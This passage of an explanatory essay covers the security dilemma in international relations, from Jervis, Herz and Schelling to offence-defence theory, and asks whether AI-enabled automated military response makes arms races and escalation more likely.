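# The security dilemma and AI-enabled deterrence: does automated response make escalation more likely?

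## What is the security dilemma?

The security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one state takes to increase its own security reduce the security of others. It is a basic idea in international relations, and it explains how states that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race or a war, even if none of them wants another's land or acts especially foolishly.

Two neighbouring states may both be content with their borders, but neither government can see the other's intentions. No higher authority can enforce promises between them or punish an attack, a condition that scholars call anarchy. The first government buys tanks in case of an invasion. The tanks may be for defence, but they could also cross the border, and the second government cannot be sure how they will be used. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis,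 points out that leaders cannot bind their successors or even their own future selves, so even a harmless neighbour may turn dangerous later. The second government therefore buys tanks too. The first government knows that it never meant any harm, so it concludes from the new tanks that it was right to worry.

Jervis reproduces a 1903 memorandum in which a British army officer, W. G. Nicholson, reasoned this way about building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. Nicholson wrote that building alone would give Britain a "considerable defensive advantage" but would give Russia a "considerable offensive advantage". If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money, but Russia would not have the only railway, so Nicholson favoured building. Jervis noticed that he never mentioned the possibility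 that neither side would build.

The security dilemma has the structure of the Stag Hunt, a game that Jervis took from Rousseau. Hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. For states, the best outcome is that both stay disarmed (4), followed by being armed while the rival is not (3), both being armed (2), and being disarmed while the rival is armed (1). If we treat these ranks as payoffs for illustration, and p is the chance that the rival stays disarmed, then staying disarmed is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Staying disarmed is therefore the better choice only if p is above one half. If being caught disarmed means destruction, and we replace the 1 with −7, p must be above nine tenths, so even a government that prefers mutual disarmament to every other outcome will arm if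 it sees more than a one-in-ten chance that its rival will.

Jervis thought this fear of being caught unprepared was the strongest driver of the security dilemma. States that can survive a surprise attack can therefore wait to see what a rival does instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear before responding, but Austria could not because it had strong powers on its borders.

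### Herz, Butterfield and Jervis

The term comes from political scientist John Herz's *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz wrote at the start of the nuclear age, but he traced the dilemma to a much older condition, in which groups live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each group gathers power because it fears attack, which makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, this "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" continues even if nobody makes a mistake.

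The British historian Herbert Butterfield approached the problem through psychology. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he observed that people at war see only the enemy's sins, while historians writing long afterwards often find two parties that were each half right, caught in a "terrible predicament". In *History and Human Relations* (1951), he traced this predicament to something he considered irreducible: people feel their own fear vividly and cannot enter into the counter-fear of the other side. In *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Booth and Wheeler (2008) contrast Butterfield with Herz, the other pioneer of the concept. In their account, Herz thought that fear creates a structure of conflict between groups, while Butterfield thought that fear grows out of people's inability to understand how their own peaceful motives could look threatening to someone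 else.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. If misunderstanding is the problem, better information about the rival should help, and sensors and software that supply it might even make peace more likely. If the structure is the problem, even an accurate picture of the rival's forces today doesn't show what the rival will do with them in ten years.

Jervis's 1978 article supplied the definition of the security dilemma that most later writers use, that "many of the means by which a state tries to increase its security" make other states less secure. His earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), dealt at length with how misjudgement feeds the dilemma. Jervis also argued that the dilemma is sharper at some times than at others, depending on the offence-defence balance (how much easier it is to attack than to defend) and on distinguishability (whether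 an observer can tell defensive forces from offensive ones). *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997), a review of the theory, noted that anarchy is constant, so it cannot by itself explain why some neighbours arm against each other and others don't.

Glaser also found a gap in the argument. If one state buys tanks and its neighbour buys the same number, both are poorer, but it is not clear why either should be less safe than before the first purchase. Jervis had said that governments tend to assume the worst when they cannot read a rival's motives. Glaser objected that this is bad logic, because a government has no reason to change its opinion of a rival without new information about it.

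Glaser, citing game-theoretic work by Andrew Kydd, argues that new information can come from what each side believes about the other's beliefs. The second government knows that it is harmless. If it thinks the first government may know this too, even without being certain, then the first government may have had no defensive reason to buy tanks, and the purchase becomes some evidence of greed (Glaser's word for wanting to expand for reasons other than security). This is a probabilistic version of Butterfield's blindness to counter-fear, and it can lead two fairly rational governments into real hostility.

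In a spiral, each side reads the other's defensive steps as hostile and answers them with more of its own. Usage varies. Some lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserve "spiral model" for conflicts fuelled by misperception and treat the "tragic" spirals of security competition separately. Booth and Wheeler would call the outcome a "security paradox" and keep "dilemma" for the choice that leaders face beforehand. They split that choice into a dilemma of interpretation (are those forces for defence or attack?) followed by a dilemma of response (should we answer with a show of strength or with reassurance?).

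### Frightened rivals and greedy ones

Jervis's 1976 book explains why the security dilemma doesn't mean that governments should simply be nicer to each other. It compares the spiral with a rival account of how conflicts start. MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* lays out both accounts step by step.

In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival and expects better behaviour. The rival, already frightened, becomes more frightened or angry and more willing to use force. The first government decides that its punishment was too mild and adds more, until a minor difference has grown into a confrontation that conciliation would have prevented.

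In the deterrence model, a government makes a concession to a greedy rival and expects better behaviour. The rival instead concludes that threats work and makes new demands. By the time the government stands firm and issues a warning, the rival has learned to ignore its warnings. The rival goes too far and sets off a war that firmness at the start would have prevented.

The handout points out that the deterrence model requires two misjudgements, because the conceding government misreads its rival and the rival then misreads the government, while the spiral model requires only one. In both models, a policy that would be right against one sort of opponent makes things worse against the other. The handout also lists conditions that should influence the choice between firmness and concession. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one. Concessions to strong states are riskier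 than concessions to weak ones, because a strong state is more likely to credit its own threats for them. Conceding assets that would help the rival take more is also riskier. The handout suggests that conciliation may be the safer policy towards an aggressive state that sincerely believes itself the victim.

Leaders seldom know what kind of opponent they face. Jervis (1988) writes in *War and Misperception* that both overestimates and underestimates of hostility have led to war. The British appeasers of the 1930s misread Hitler, and their opponents, who read him better, still failed to see that only war would stop him. Before 1914, British officials debated Germany's intentions with great skill, but historians still cannot say for sure whether the answer that guided policy was correct.

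A rival's actions may not reveal its motives, since fear of loss and hope of gain can produce identical behaviour. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Western leaders took the attack as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) reports that Stalin now seems to have approved it only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist. The Cuban missile crisis is even harder to interpret. It looks at first like two frightened powers trying to keep each other in check. But Khrushchev wanted the missiles partly to put pressure on West Berlin, which looks offensive. His reasons for caring so much about Berlin look defensive again, since he wanted to keep West Germany free of nuclear weapons and prop up East Germany.

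Theorists disagree about how states should handle this uncertainty. Booth and Wheeler quote Barry Posen's advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". Glaser disagrees, because worst-case planning can support policies that provoke the rival they were meant to hold off. Glaser's argument seems stronger, since always assuming the worst means treating every opponent as greedy, which will backfire when the opponent is frightened.

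### Deterrence and escalation

Deterrence, as distinct from Jervis's model, means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect it to fail or to bring more harm than it is worth. Deterrence by denial makes the attacker doubt that the attack would succeed, as minefields, air defences and garrisons do. Deterrence by punishment threatens severe retaliation even if the attack succeeds. Nuclear weapons deter mostly by punishment.

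A threat of nuclear retaliation can work against another nuclear power only if the weapons survive long enough for someone to use them. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States usually rely on missile submarines for this, because an attacker has trouble finding them all. Two states that both have this capability have much less reason to hurry in a crisis.

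When one state improves its ability to deny success to an attacker, it can weaken its rival's ability to deter it by threatening punishment. The George W. Bush administration justified its missile defences as protection against limited attacks by states such as Iran and North Korea. Critics replied, as Booth and Wheeler recount, that the United States might one day destroy most of an enemy's missiles on the ground and rely on its defences to intercept the rest.

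When deterrence fails or a conflict grows, the growth can come about in three ways.

- Deliberate escalation is chosen. In February 1917 Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, although its leaders expected this to bring the United States into the war.
- Inadvertent escalation follows from a chosen act whose effect on the rival was unforeseen. In the autumn of 1950 American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border. Washington did not expect China to enter the war in force, and China did.
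- Accidental escalation comes from an error or an unauthorised act. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow.

Accidental and deliberate escalation can overlap. A false radar alarm is an accident, but a commander who believes it and fires has made a decision, and to outsiders the result looks like a deliberate attack. If a machine fires on the same alarm, the human decision was made earlier, perhaps years earlier, when someone chose what the machine should count as an attack.

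### What "algorithmic deterrence" can mean

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) argued that AI would sharpen the security dilemma between the United States and China because neither could know how the other would use AI in battle or how powerful the technology would become. He also stressed that AI is not a single weapon, since militaries build it into tanks, submarines, command centres and supply systems.

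The term "algorithmic deterrence" is imprecise because it covers any deterrence in which software detects threats, recommends responses or carries them out. How much of the decision is left to people varies greatly among these uses.

| What the software does | What people still do | Examples in use |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts data | Interpret the result and decide | Project Maven, an American programme begun in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage; the computers behind missile early warning |
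| Recommends an action | Approve each action (human in the loop) | Habsora, an Israeli system that proposes targets; Patriot air-defence batteries in semi-automatic mode |
| Acts unless someone stops it | Watch, and interrupt if necessary (human on the loop) | Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles; Patriot in automatic mode |
| Acts alone | Decide beforehand when and where to use it | Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles over an area and dives on radars; software that blocks intrusions on a military network |

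From here on, "automated response" means a military reaction that a machine starts without waiting for a human decision in that instance. Phalanx and Harpy fit this definition, but Maven does not, however advanced its software, and neither does a Patriot battery whose crew must approve each shot.

The weapons that fire without human approval mostly do narrow jobs, such as attacking radars or shooting at missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for people to deliberate. A mistake by one of them can kill people without necessarily starting a war. No government has acknowledged a nuclear force that would launch with no person anywhere in the sequence. But software already sorts the warning data that nuclear commanders would see, and this matters even where people make every formal decision, because a president with a few minutes to respond decides based on what the screens show. A software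 recommendation also comes close to being a decision when the person who must approve it has ten seconds and tends to trust the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Critics of military AI often say that it will make states trigger-happy. Part of their claim is that AI will lower the response threshold, which is how probable an attack must seem before a person or a machine responds to it. Speed is a separate property. A machine could be set to fire only when an attack is almost certain, and then fire within a second, while a nervous officer might take ten minutes and fire on a hunch. Anyone who argues that automation is dangerous because it is fast therefore also has to explain what people would have done with the extra time.

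To judge whether automated response makes escalation more likely, the fair comparison is with the same forces in the same crisis, but with people doing the work that software would take over. People can also escalate a crisis, as when Soviet officers shot down a U-2 over Cuba without orders in 1962. Automation might feed a spiral over years, as each side sees the other's new systems and arms against them. It might also cause escalation within minutes, through a false alarm, a response too quick to call back, or one side's fear that the other is about to strike first. The effect of automation could differ between these two routes, and in either case it could also reduce the risk. For example, a system that assures a government it can still retaliate after an attack removes a reason to strike early.

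## When does it lead to arms races and first strikes?

Jervis used his two variables, the offence-defence balance and distinguishability, to explain why the security dilemma is severe between some neighbours and hardly noticeable between others.

### Two variables, four combinations

Jervis asked two questions about the offence-defence balance. One is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If 50 cents is enough, an arms race slows down by itself. The state answers its rival's extra $100 million with $50 million, the rival responds with $25 million, and the increases soon become too small to matter. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, the state answers the same $100 million with $120 million, the rival responds with $144 million, and the race speeds up.

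The other question is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or wait to be attacked. The answer matters most in a crisis, when a government has no time to add to its forces.

Geography and technology do most to determine whether attack or defence has the advantage. Oceans and mountains slow attackers and expose them as they cross. Weapons that an enemy can easily destroy at their bases favour attack, because their owner must use them or risk losing them. But a bomber that is easy to shoot down only after take-off gives neither side a reason to strike first.

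Distinguishability is harder to pin down. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thought this went too far, since forts and fixed guns cannot be used to invade. Russia's railway tracks were also defensive, because they were wider than its neighbours' and made it harder for any army, including Russia's, to cross the border by train. Other cases are ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive because they can only hit planes that come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its troops.

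Nuclear weapons reverse these categories. A system that protects cities counts as offensive, because a government that no longer feared retaliation would be freer to attack. Missile submarines count as defensive, because they can be used to retaliate against cities but are of little use for hunting other missile submarines. Jervis also relied on the fact that submarine missiles in the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. That part of the argument is outdated, since the American Trident II missile is accurate enough to threaten missile silos.

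The two variables give four combinations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell defensive forces from offensive ones** | Arms races are likely, and a crisis gives both sides a reason to strike first | The dilemma exists but is mild, and both sides can be fairly safe at once |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may still pay | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces, and aggressors give themselves away |

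Europe before 1914 is Jervis's example of the worst combination, because leaders believed that attack was much stronger than defence and saw little difference between an army that could defend and one that could invade. But Jervis admitted that his theory cannot easily explain how the same governments got through several earlier crises without a war.

He thinks the combination of strong defences and ambiguous forces comes closest to describing most of history. In Europe in the decades after about 1660, for example, fortresses had recovered much of the strength they had lost to artillery, but the armies and mobile guns that supported them could also attack a neighbour.

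Jervis had no historical case in which attack has the advantage and observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. He imagined a world in which both superpowers relied on missile submarines and became very good at finding each other's. The early 1930s may come close. Most governments at the disarmament conferences agreed that heavy tanks and heavy mobile guns were especially useful to an attacker, and President Roosevelt's delegates maintained that these weapons had made attack dominant again. Few others agreed that attack was dominant, and Jervis suspected that the Americans may not have believed it themselves.

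The 1922 naval settlement between the United States and Japan comes closest to a real case of the safest combination. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands apart from Hawaii. Japan could still have seized the Philippines but could hardly have gone further, while an American fleet would have had to cross the ocean to Japan without protected bases. The settlement held until Japan withdrew in the mid-1930s.

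Jervis also placed pre-1914 Europe in this safest category, based on its technology alone. Trenches and machine guns made defence overwhelmingly strong, and if governments had understood this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of towards the enemy's territory. Europe in the same period also illustrates the worst case because its leaders misjudged these weapons.

### How much trust does restraint require?

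The Stag Hunt shows how the two variables affect a single government's choice. Suppose the earlier payoffs of 4, 3 and 2 stay the same, but a government that holds back while its rival arms gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint has an expected payoff of 4p and arming has one of p + 2, so restraint is the better choice only if p is above two thirds.

Suppose better defences make it less disastrous to be caught without a large army, and the last payoff rises from 0 to 1.5. Restraint is then worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p), and it beats arming whenever p is above one third. A government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 50% would have armed before but now holds back, even though it trusts its rival no more. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side has more reason to expect restraint from the other.

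Distinguishability changes p itself, because a government that sees its neighbour spending on forts instead of tanks can raise its estimate that the neighbour means to stay at home. The inference is not entirely safe, since forts on one border can free an army to attack across another. Jervis recalls Churchill's report that in 1936 the German foreign minister explained the purpose of Germany's western fortifications by saying that once France could no longer enter German territory, the countries of Central Europe would start to see their foreign policies differently.

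### From arming to shooting

An arms race can go on for decades without fighting. In a crisis, a state also fears that its rival is about to attack, and has to decide whether to attack first.

Suppose that a government loses nothing if peace holds, 60 if it strikes first, and 100 if it is struck first. If the chance that the rival will attack is q, waiting has an expected loss of 100q, so striking first is better once q is above 60%. If new weapons make a first strike more effective and reduce the attacker's loss to 30, the threshold falls to 30%, and the government will attack on weaker evidence. Protecting its own forces raises the threshold. If the government would lose only 65 by being struck first and still 60 by striking first, it has to be more than 92% sure of an attack before striking first is better.

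The rival faces the same choice, which seems to make matters worse. Each side fears an attack, fears that the other side fears one, and fears that the other side knows this. The American economist Thomas Schelling named this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), later a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* (reissued as Schelling, 1980). He asked whether such fears really build on each other when both sides calculate rationally. His example is a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

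In Schelling's first model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, being surprised is worth −h, and simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side has a fixed chance P of attacking when it should not, through madness or a mistake, and both sides know P. A side that attacks expects (1 − P)h. A side that waits expects (1 − P) − Ph, ignoring its own chance of error, which does not affect the comparison. Waiting is better as long as P is below 1 − h.

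If h is 0.5, the limit for P is also 0.5. At a P of 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so both sides wait. Each can see that the other has good reason to wait, so neither fears that the other will attack out of fear. If P is above the limit for even one side, its rival has to attack in self-defence. The dangerous side foresees this and attacks too. The chance of attack therefore either stays where the original risks put it or war becomes certain, with no gradual rise as the two sides' fears compound.

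Schelling then found conditions under which the fears would compound, one of which is nervousness. If the householder's hand shakes more as he becomes more frightened, the burglar sees it and becomes more frightened too. Each becomes more likely to shoot, even though neither has made a decision.

The other condition is an imperfect warning system, which can lead even two calm and rational governments to raise the risk. Such a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and for a given amount of money and skill, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A government that thinks an attack has become more probable will therefore lower its response threshold, which means it misses fewer real attacks but acts on more false alarms. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to lower its own threshold.

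How far this goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each government has a 2% chance of attacking on a false alarm when it isn't worried about the other, and that this chance rises by half a percentage point for every point of risk it sees in its rival. The two will settle at 4% each. If the rise is 0.9 points instead, they settle at 20%, and if it is a full point or more, they never settle. Schelling's equations can likewise lead to a stable balance or an explosive one.

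He added that the feedback can also be calming, a qualification that writers on the subject often leave out. A rival on high alert is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake would do the attacker more harm, which gives a government a reason to be more careful.

When the security dilemma does push both sides toward striking first, both would be better off with less sensitive warning systems. An agreement to make them less sensitive would be hard to enforce, because a threshold consists mostly of instructions about how long to wait and how sure to be, which inspectors can't see from outside. Schelling suggested that the richer side might do better to pay for improvements to its rival's warning system. The model applies whether officers or software read the sensors. Software removes the effect of an operator's nervousness, but a government can still change the software's threshold when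 tension rises.

### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

The governments Schelling described worry about a deliberate attack or a false alarm. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the American political scientist Barry Posen described a third way for a nuclear war to start. In his scenario, two sides fight a conventional war and want to keep it conventional, but one side's operations damage the other's nuclear forces.

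Posen examined NATO's plans for a war with the Soviet Union. To control the air over Central Europe, NATO aircraft would have attacked Soviet radars, command posts and airfields, some of which would also have helped the Soviet Union detect or launch a nuclear attack. The US Navy planned to send submarines into the Barents Sea, where the Soviet Union kept many of its missile submarines. An American admiral might have seen this as a way to protect Atlantic convoys, but to Soviet leaders it would have looked like the start of an effort to destroy their ability to retaliate. They would have had to judge it with damaged radars and broken communications.

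In the calculation above, each lost submarine makes waiting riskier, because less will be left to retaliate with tomorrow. This lowers the estimated chance of attack at which a state would act. The loss also raises that estimate, because it looks like evidence that the rival is preparing to strike. Jervis noticed the same danger in 1978. He thought the United States could design a force to defend its shipping without endangering Soviet missile submarines, though it would be difficult.

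Posen's argument rests on plans and geography, because NATO and the Soviet Union never fought the war he analysed. A sceptic could object that the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, so losing a few submarines would not have pushed any sane leader into a nuclear exchange. This objection is reasonable for a country with a very large arsenal, but weaker for one whose second-strike capability depends on a few dozen missiles or a handful of submarines.

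### Van Evera and 1914

*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) gives the broadest statement of the case that offensive advantage causes war. It lists ten dangers that appear when conquest is easy or leaders think it is, including that states expand to get safer borders, resist each other's gains more fiercely, keep more secrets, bargain less and become "more trigger-happy".

Van Evera illustrated this last point with troop numbers. Suppose a surprise attack turns a rival's two-to-one superiority into a two-to-one inferiority. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to conquer, the change means little, because neither side could conquer the other before or after it. If an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's strength, the rival could have conquered the side that struck first, but after the surprise attack that side can conquer the rival.

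Easy conquest produces two motives for attacking early. A state starts a pre-emptive war because it thinks an attack on it is imminent, and a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later.

Van Evera found both motives in 1914, a case he first set out in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984). European armies had convinced themselves that the attacker would win the next war quickly. Germany planned to defeat France within weeks and then turn on Russia, and its plan required troops to seize the Belgian railway junction at Liège almost as soon as mobilisation began. French generals warned their government that each day's delay in calling up reservists would lose at least 15 kilometres of French territory. Russia began military preparations in secret, then ordered full mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany followed on 1 August. German generals also preferred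 to fight soon because they feared that Russia's army reforms would make it unbeatable by about 1917.

Jervis pointed out that nobody in 1914 believed in a naval first strike, because everyone knew how dangerous mines, submarines and coastal guns were to an attacking fleet. Each navy prepared to defend itself while the armies rushed at each other. In the same week, the same governments acted cautiously at sea, where they thought defence was strong, and hastily on land, where they thought attack was. The comparison is limited because the navies were responding to a war that the armies had already made almost unavoidable.

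Some historians and political scientists reject the view that frightened governments stumbled into World War I. Keir Lieber, in *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007), used sources that became available after the Cold War to argue that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and chose it anyway because they wanted to dominate Europe. If Lieber is right about Germany, the most famous example of the security dilemma is partly a case of greed. The French and Russian fear of mobilizing a day late would still be real, but it would explain how quickly the war began more than why.

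### Can anyone measure the balance?

Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, observed that scholars had drawn most of their hypotheses about offensive advantage from the First World War and then used the same war as their main test. A proper test requires measuring the balance between offense and defense in other periods, and critics have long doubted that anyone can do this.

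The offence-defence balance is the gap between how well a state does by attacking and how well the same state does by defending. Some writers confuse it with the balance of power, which Fearon illustrates with the tank. Germany used tanks to overrun France, but it had worked out how to use them before its enemies did, so it might have done just as well if France had attacked first. Its victory therefore doesn't show that tanks gave attack the advantage in the 1930s, as people often say. In the 1970s and 1980s, when both NATO and the Warsaw Pact knew how to use tanks, analysts thought that defence had the advantage on a front full of them.

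Fearon proposed judging the balance between attack and defence by how wars are fought. Defence is strong if fairly equal armies fight for years without a decision, and attack is strong if a few battles decide the war. By this measure, defence was strong in Europe from 1648 to 1789, and attack was stronger from 1815 to 1914. Wars were more frequent and on average bloodier in the first period, although Jervis's theory would lead us to expect more war in the second.

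Fearon suggested that easy conquest also makes rulers afraid to fight. When defence is strong, a king can fight over a border province with little risk to his throne. But war is more likely to end in total victory or total defeat when attack is strong, so even greedy rulers hesitate to risk losing their capital. Fearon also found two facts that support the theory. Neighbours fight far more often than distant states, and the major powers have not fought each other since nuclear weapons made conquest hopeless.

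His measure has its own weakness, because governments choose which wars to start and prefer those they expect to win quickly. Bismarck's short victories may reflect his careful timing as much as nineteenth-century weapons.

Van Evera accepted that Fearon's argument was logical but replied that very few leaders in history had called for caution because attack was strong. He judged the nineteenth century differently partly because he counted diplomacy as part of the offence-defence balance. He treated the readiness of a power such as Britain to help victims of aggression as an advantage for defence. Fearon objected that this comes close to saying that wars are less likely when states act to prevent them. The objection is a good one, because most of the original theory's appeal was that it explained war by factors outside diplomats' control.

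Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offence-defence balance more strictly, as the ratio of what an attacker must spend to take territory to what the defender must spend to hold it, assuming that both use their forces as well as possible. Analysts can then estimate the balance the way military staffs estimate the outcome of campaigns. This answers the complaint that the term is meaningless, but the definition covers only the real balance, not what leaders believe it to be. In 1914 the real balance favoured defence, but leaders believed it favoured offence. Van Evera thought that beliefs had the larger effect. If he was right, even an accurate estimate of the real balance would not have predicted the war.

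### Is offensive advantage always worse?

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, extends one of Fearon's models and challenges the assumption that states do worse as attack gets stronger. It finds that states do best when defence is very strong, worst when attack and defence are about equal, and somewhat better again when attack is very strong.

The model has two identical states, each with resources worth 1 per period. Each state spends a share of its resources on arms and decides whether to attack. In peace they divide the issues in dispute equally. In war the loser disappears, and the winner takes over its territory and never needs to buy arms again.

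When defence is very strong, a few arms are enough to deter an attack, and both states keep most of their resources. As attack becomes stronger, they have to spend more to keep the peace. Arms are most valuable when attacker and defender have equal chances of winning, because a slightly larger army then affects the outcome most. States therefore spend the most in this middle range, and if they do fight, the war is long and destructive. When attack is very strong, striking first matters more than being well armed, so states spend less and their wars end sooner.

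Peace can also become more fragile as states spend more on arms, because removing the rival for good becomes more attractive. In the simplest version of the model, suppose the disputed issues are worth 0.2 per period, the rival's territory 0.5 and the costs of war 0.2, and each period counts for 0.9 of the one before. If a is the share of resources spent on arms, peace is better than attacking as long as the attacker's chance of winning is below (0.9(1 − a) + 0.1) / 1.35. This limit is about 67% when 10% of resources go to arms, and about 54% when 30% do.

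Bressler and colleagues find a historical parallel in Japan, where more than a century of civil war ended when better military organisation and new technology allowed three successive warlords to unify the country around 1600, and a long peace followed. They urge caution about the result because governments have often expected a quick victory but fought a war of attrition, as Germany did in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq in Iran in 1980. They also note that states can end their rivalry without war by federating.

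The right-hand side of the U needs even more caution in a nuclear age. It assumes that the winner survives to enjoy a world without rivals, and that the winner's gains can make up for the loser's destruction. If two countries can each destroy the other's cities after being attacked, neither can win such a world. The left-hand side and the middle apply more widely. Between states at peace, a shift towards attack means higher spending just to maintain their positions.

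### What if the other side is simply greedy?

Many wars begin because a state wants something more than security. Randall Schweller made this a central objection to security dilemma theory in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), arguing that if all states wanted only security, they would have nothing to be insecure about. On this view, the security dilemma distracts from the predatory states that cause most wars.

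Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, used standard databases of conflict to classify 79 interstate wars between 1816 and 1997. He counted a war as pre-emptive or preventive if a state that accepted the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His best estimate is that 29% of the wars (about 23) were of this kind and that the rest were attempts to change the existing order. The states that started pre-emptive or preventive wars had on average less than half the power of the states they attacked, which suggests some desperation. The other attackers tended to attack countries with half their strength or less.

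The figures partly support Schweller, because they suggest that fear alone does not start most wars. But they probably understate the role of fear. A state that invades a neighbour to get a safer border wants to change the existing order, so it counts as revisionist in such a database, even though Jervis would regard it as a typical victim of the security dilemma.

Glaser replies that a state can be both greedy and insecure, and frightening such a state further gives it a second reason to attack. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* also extends Jervis's two variables to greedy opponents. Strong defences make it easier to deter a greedy state and safer to live beside a peaceful one, so a government that cannot tell which kind of rival it faces gains from them either way. If attack has the advantage, the forces that would stop a greedy rival would also alarm a peaceful one, so the government has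 to guess which it faces.

Glaser argued in *Realists as Optimists* (1994/95) that restraint can help rivals judge a state's motives. A state that buys only defensive weapons gives up the chance to conquer, which a greedy state would be less willing to do than a peaceful one. Rivals can therefore learn more from this choice than from a speech about peaceful intentions. The method works only where rivals can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and where defence is strong enough that a state can show restraint without endangering its survival.

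Leaders cannot see a rival's intentions, so they can fear a neighbor that has no plans to attack. The possibility is worth worrying about because some states are aggressive.

### Why are pre-emptive wars so rare?

Pre-emptive wars are rare, which suggests that first-strike advantages are less dangerous than Schelling and Van Evera feared. An article from the Carnegie Council reports that the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three in a century: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967, which Israel began with a surprise attack on Egypt's air force. If Lieber's account of German ambitions is right, the First World War may not belong on that list. Most of the fear-driven wars in Lindley's count were therefore probably preventive rather than pre-emptive, although his data cannot separate the two.

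Attacking first does political damage that a purely military calculation leaves out. In October 1973, Israeli leaders learned a few hours in advance that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. They decided against an air strike, largely because they would need American help and did not want to look like the aggressor. In the earlier example, this is like increasing the first striker's loss from 60 to 90, so even a government that is 85% sure of an attack does better to wait.

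Game Theory 101's online lesson *Preemptive War* summarises another explanation, based on bargaining. Suppose that two equal states dispute territory worth 100 and that war would cost each of them 20. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 30 from a war and would do better with any division that gives it more than that. If striking first raises the chance of victory to 60%, each expects 40 from attacking, and a deal is still possible as long as both get at least 40. If it raises the chance to 75%, each expects 55. Together they would need 110, but there is only 100 to share, so no deal can hold. A first-strike advantage rules out every peaceful settlement only if it exceeds the cost of war, which it seldom does. Smaller advantages still leave less room for compromise, so they can contribute to wars that nobody would classify as pre-emptive.

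The Carnegie Council article gives another reason, which is that governments are rarely sure what a rival's preparations mean. Troops may move towards a border to prepare an invasion or to respond to the other side's troop movements. Leaders who know this tend to wait for better evidence, and usually the attack does not come. They wait because they are in doubt, so a warning that seems certain removes this restraint, whether or not the warning is correct.

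## Does military AI make defensive moves look more threatening?

A government that adopts military AI for its own protection can alarm a rival, either because the rival cannot tell what the software is for or because it believes the software makes attack easier. These two causes of alarm correspond to Jervis's two variables, and both can arise years before any crisis.

### What can a rival see?

An analyst can count tanks or missile silos in satellite photographs and work out from their range and position what they could do. Cold War inspectors could also distinguish missiles that looked alike. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate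 Military AI Risks* and point out that nobody has an equivalent test for AI. Researchers can partly reconstruct what happens inside a neural network, but their methods are too immature to settle disputes between experts, let alone rival governments.

Finding out which AI model a rival has bought may reveal little about its plans, because one model can do many jobs, and the one that drafts supply schedules may also help choose targets. The US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, adopted an AI strategy in January 2026 that gives leading commercial models to three million soldiers and civilian staff, at every classification level. Another project in the strategy develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision) for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

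Software can also change quickly. A tank's gun stays the same overnight, but an update could allow an armed patrol drone that used to wait for orders to pick its own targets. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, describes Ukraine's TFL-1 guidance system, which lets a drone continue by itself to a target that a person has chosen if jamming cuts the link to its operator. From the ground, a drone with this ability looks much like one without it.

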